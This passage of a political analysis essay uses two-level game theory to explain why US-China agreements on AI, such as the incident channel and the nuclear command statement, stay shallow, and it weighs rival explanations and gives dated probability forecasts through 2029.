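The theory is much weaker at explaining when agreements happen. Before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons such as drones. At the summit they announced only talks, and the nuclear statement came a year later. No ratifier in either country had obviously changed in the meantime.

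Huxiu's commentary explains the 2026 results differently, inferring from the timing that the cargo ship near miss led to the channel. CNN published the story on 18 September, the two teams ended their talks on 20 September, and the agreement followed within a week. The commentary acknowledges that neither government has connected the near miss to the channel. The story can't explain the dialogue, which the leaders had agreed to in May. It may have made the channel easier to defend, and officials may have known about the error long before the public did.

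The agreements were all shallow. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined an agreement's depth as the difference between what governments do under it and what they would have done without it. By that measure, the nuclear statement has almost no depth, and the incident channel will have some if it makes a government send a warning it would rather withhold. Two-level game theory predicts shallow agreements because a leader who chooses terms that nobody at home will fight over usually ends up with terms that change little, but most rival theories predict shallow agreements too.

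Chip controls have tightened close to AI diplomacy under both presidents:

| Summit | Nearby change in chip controls |
|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | Broader limits on AI chips, 17 October 2023 |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | New limits on memory chips and 140 additions to the Entity List, 2 December 2024 |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | New rule on remote access, 16 November 2026 |

Washington can tighten controls without Beijing's consent, and the strongest supporters of controls are a different group from the people who have to run a warning line. An administration can therefore satisfy one group without losing the other's support.

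Domestic politics also affected the timing of the new rule in November 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested on the day of the rule that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, concern for the relationship had delayed a security measure until the Nvidia scandal made further delay too politically damaging at home. A government that considered only the balance of power would have had little reason to act that week, three days before a summit. But the scandal probably didn't determine the whole content of the rule, since Morrison Foerster notes that people in the industry had generally anticipated some of its provisions.

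### Rival explanations

Five other explanations could also account for why the agreements are shallow and why there are no limits on training, so neither fact shows which explanation is right. Each explanation implies that something different would have to change before a deeper agreement could pass.

| Explanation | Why agreements stay shallow | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic ratifiers | Deeper terms hurt someone who can block them | Terms change when a ratifier changes and little else does |
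| Prisoner's dilemma between unitary states | Each country gains by racing while the other holds back | Cooperation deepens once each can punish a breach quickly, whatever ratifiers want |
| Relative gains | Each country fears that the other will gain more | An unequal deal fails even though both would benefit and no ratifier objects |
| Distrust over verification | Neither can tell whether the other complies | A reliable inspection method appears and governments soon use it |
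| Leaders' own views | Trump doesn't want global rules | A new leader gets deeper terms from the same ratifiers |
| Lack of expertise | Officials can't draft or run detailed terms | Better-qualified teams produce detailed terms under the same leaders |

The prisoner's dilemma treats each country as one player. It explains well why a training limit is difficult, as in the example of the country that cheats for two years. It is less useful for explaining why the Treasury secretary attacked the Commerce Department on television in November 2026. Its defenders can argue that such quarrels affect details and dates, while the incentive to race determines whether there is a limit at all.

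Joseph Grieco gave the relative-gains argument a simple form in 1988. If a country gains *V* from an agreement and its partner gains *W*, the country's satisfaction is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose a chip deal is worth 4 points to the United States and 8 to China. Then *U* for the United States is 4 − 4*k*, and it will refuse once *k* is above 1, although it would gain from the deal. If a warning line gives each country 4, *U* is 4 whatever the value of *k*. This matches the pattern so far. It also matches Trump's own reason for resisting new guardrails in September, which was that he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

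Relative gains and domestic politics are hard to separate as explanations because ratifiers can care about relative gains too. A senator who votes against chip sales to keep China behind fits both. The rules for the incident channel could help distinguish them. Suppose both countries would benefit equally from reporting how a model failed, but the final text leaves this out because one intelligence agency or laboratory objected. Of the two explanations, only domestic politics would account for the omission.

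Distrust over verification resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that a government may want to comply and still be unable to prove it. An offer of inspections would help distinguish a government that plans to cheat from one that merely distrusts its rival. The first should resist inspectors, while the second should welcome them if they can protect its secrets. Neither the United States nor China has made such an offer on AI.

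The leaders' views explain some of the record. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Biden was much friendlier to AI regulation and got no deeper agreement from Xi, so Trump's opposition can't be the whole explanation. It may still be enough on its own to prevent a limit until 2029.

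The Geneva talks are the one good piece of evidence that a lack of expertise has held back agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted to politics and trade. China's delegation also included its main AI regulators, so the mismatch was probably smaller than this suggests. Beijing may also have chosen diplomats because it wanted to talk about export controls. Lack of expertise is a good explanation for why the channel has not produced definitions, but not for why there is no training limit, because neither president has asked his officials to draft one.

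Domestic ratifiers seem to explain the form of the agreements and the timing of the latest chip rule better than the rival explanations do. The evidence for their role is weaker on training limits, because no leader has yet sought domestic approval for one and so there is no case of a ratifier refusing it.

### Predictions

The estimates imply forecasts that events could prove wrong. The probabilities below are rough judgments as of 5 December 2026.

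| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi announce a binding limit on AI at the Miami summit | 15 December 2026 | 1% |
| Both governments confirm that a round of the AI dialogue has taken place since September 2026 | 30 June 2027 | 80% |
| Both publicly name the offices that will run the incident channel | 31 December 2027 | 45% |
| Both publish matching commitments against misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists | 31 December 2027 | 40% |
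| Both publish the same sentence on human control over conventional military operations | 31 December 2027 | 15% |
| Washington licenses Blackwell chips for China in explicit return for safety commitments | 31 December 2027 | 2% |
| The two governments agree on a verified limit on training | 20 January 2029 | 4% |
| A US president sends the Senate an AI treaty with China | 20 January 2029 | 1% |

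If the agreements with near-zero forecasts never happen, that would be weak evidence for two-level theory, because every rival explanation also implies that they won't. A verified limit agreed without a prior shock would be strong evidence against the estimate that the American win-set contains no such limit.

The forecasts in the middle are more informative. If neither government had named an office for the channel by the end of 2027, an agreement that required almost nothing of them would have stalled. Reports of an agency refusing to take part would suggest that a ratifier was blocking it, while repeated meetings without a usable draft would suggest inexperience. If the leaders stopped mentioning the channel, the most likely reason would be that they had never cared much about it.

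### What could change the estimates quickly

A serious AI accident would change what ratifiers expect to happen without an agreement. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and opened it for signature five months later. That convention only required countries to give warnings and information about accidents, and governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. After a comparable AI accident, governments would probably strengthen the incident channel long before they agreed to a limit on training.

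The effect would also depend on whom people blamed. If a criminal used an open model to shut down hospitals in both countries, joint action would become much easier to defend. If Americans traced the attack to the Chinese state, Congress would be more likely to tighten chip controls than to approve an agreement.

A new tariff fight could interrupt the AI talks sooner, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI, because the September round took place within the trade consultations. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Ng.

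Ng reported that in Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them led. Both men's positions could change within about two years. The Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in autumn 2027, when it could give Xi another term or reveal a successor. If Trump changed his mind about AI risk, he could make new political commitments immediately, but he would still need Congress for an enforceable limit on training.

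The Democratic majority that takes over Congress in January will probably change little at first, because both parties support chip controls and no AI agreement is waiting for a vote. The November 2028 presidential election matters more. If a candidate won after campaigning for a deal with China, senators would have a reason to reconsider their positions. A winner who had campaigned against one could end the dialogue and the channel in January 2029 without anyone's consent.
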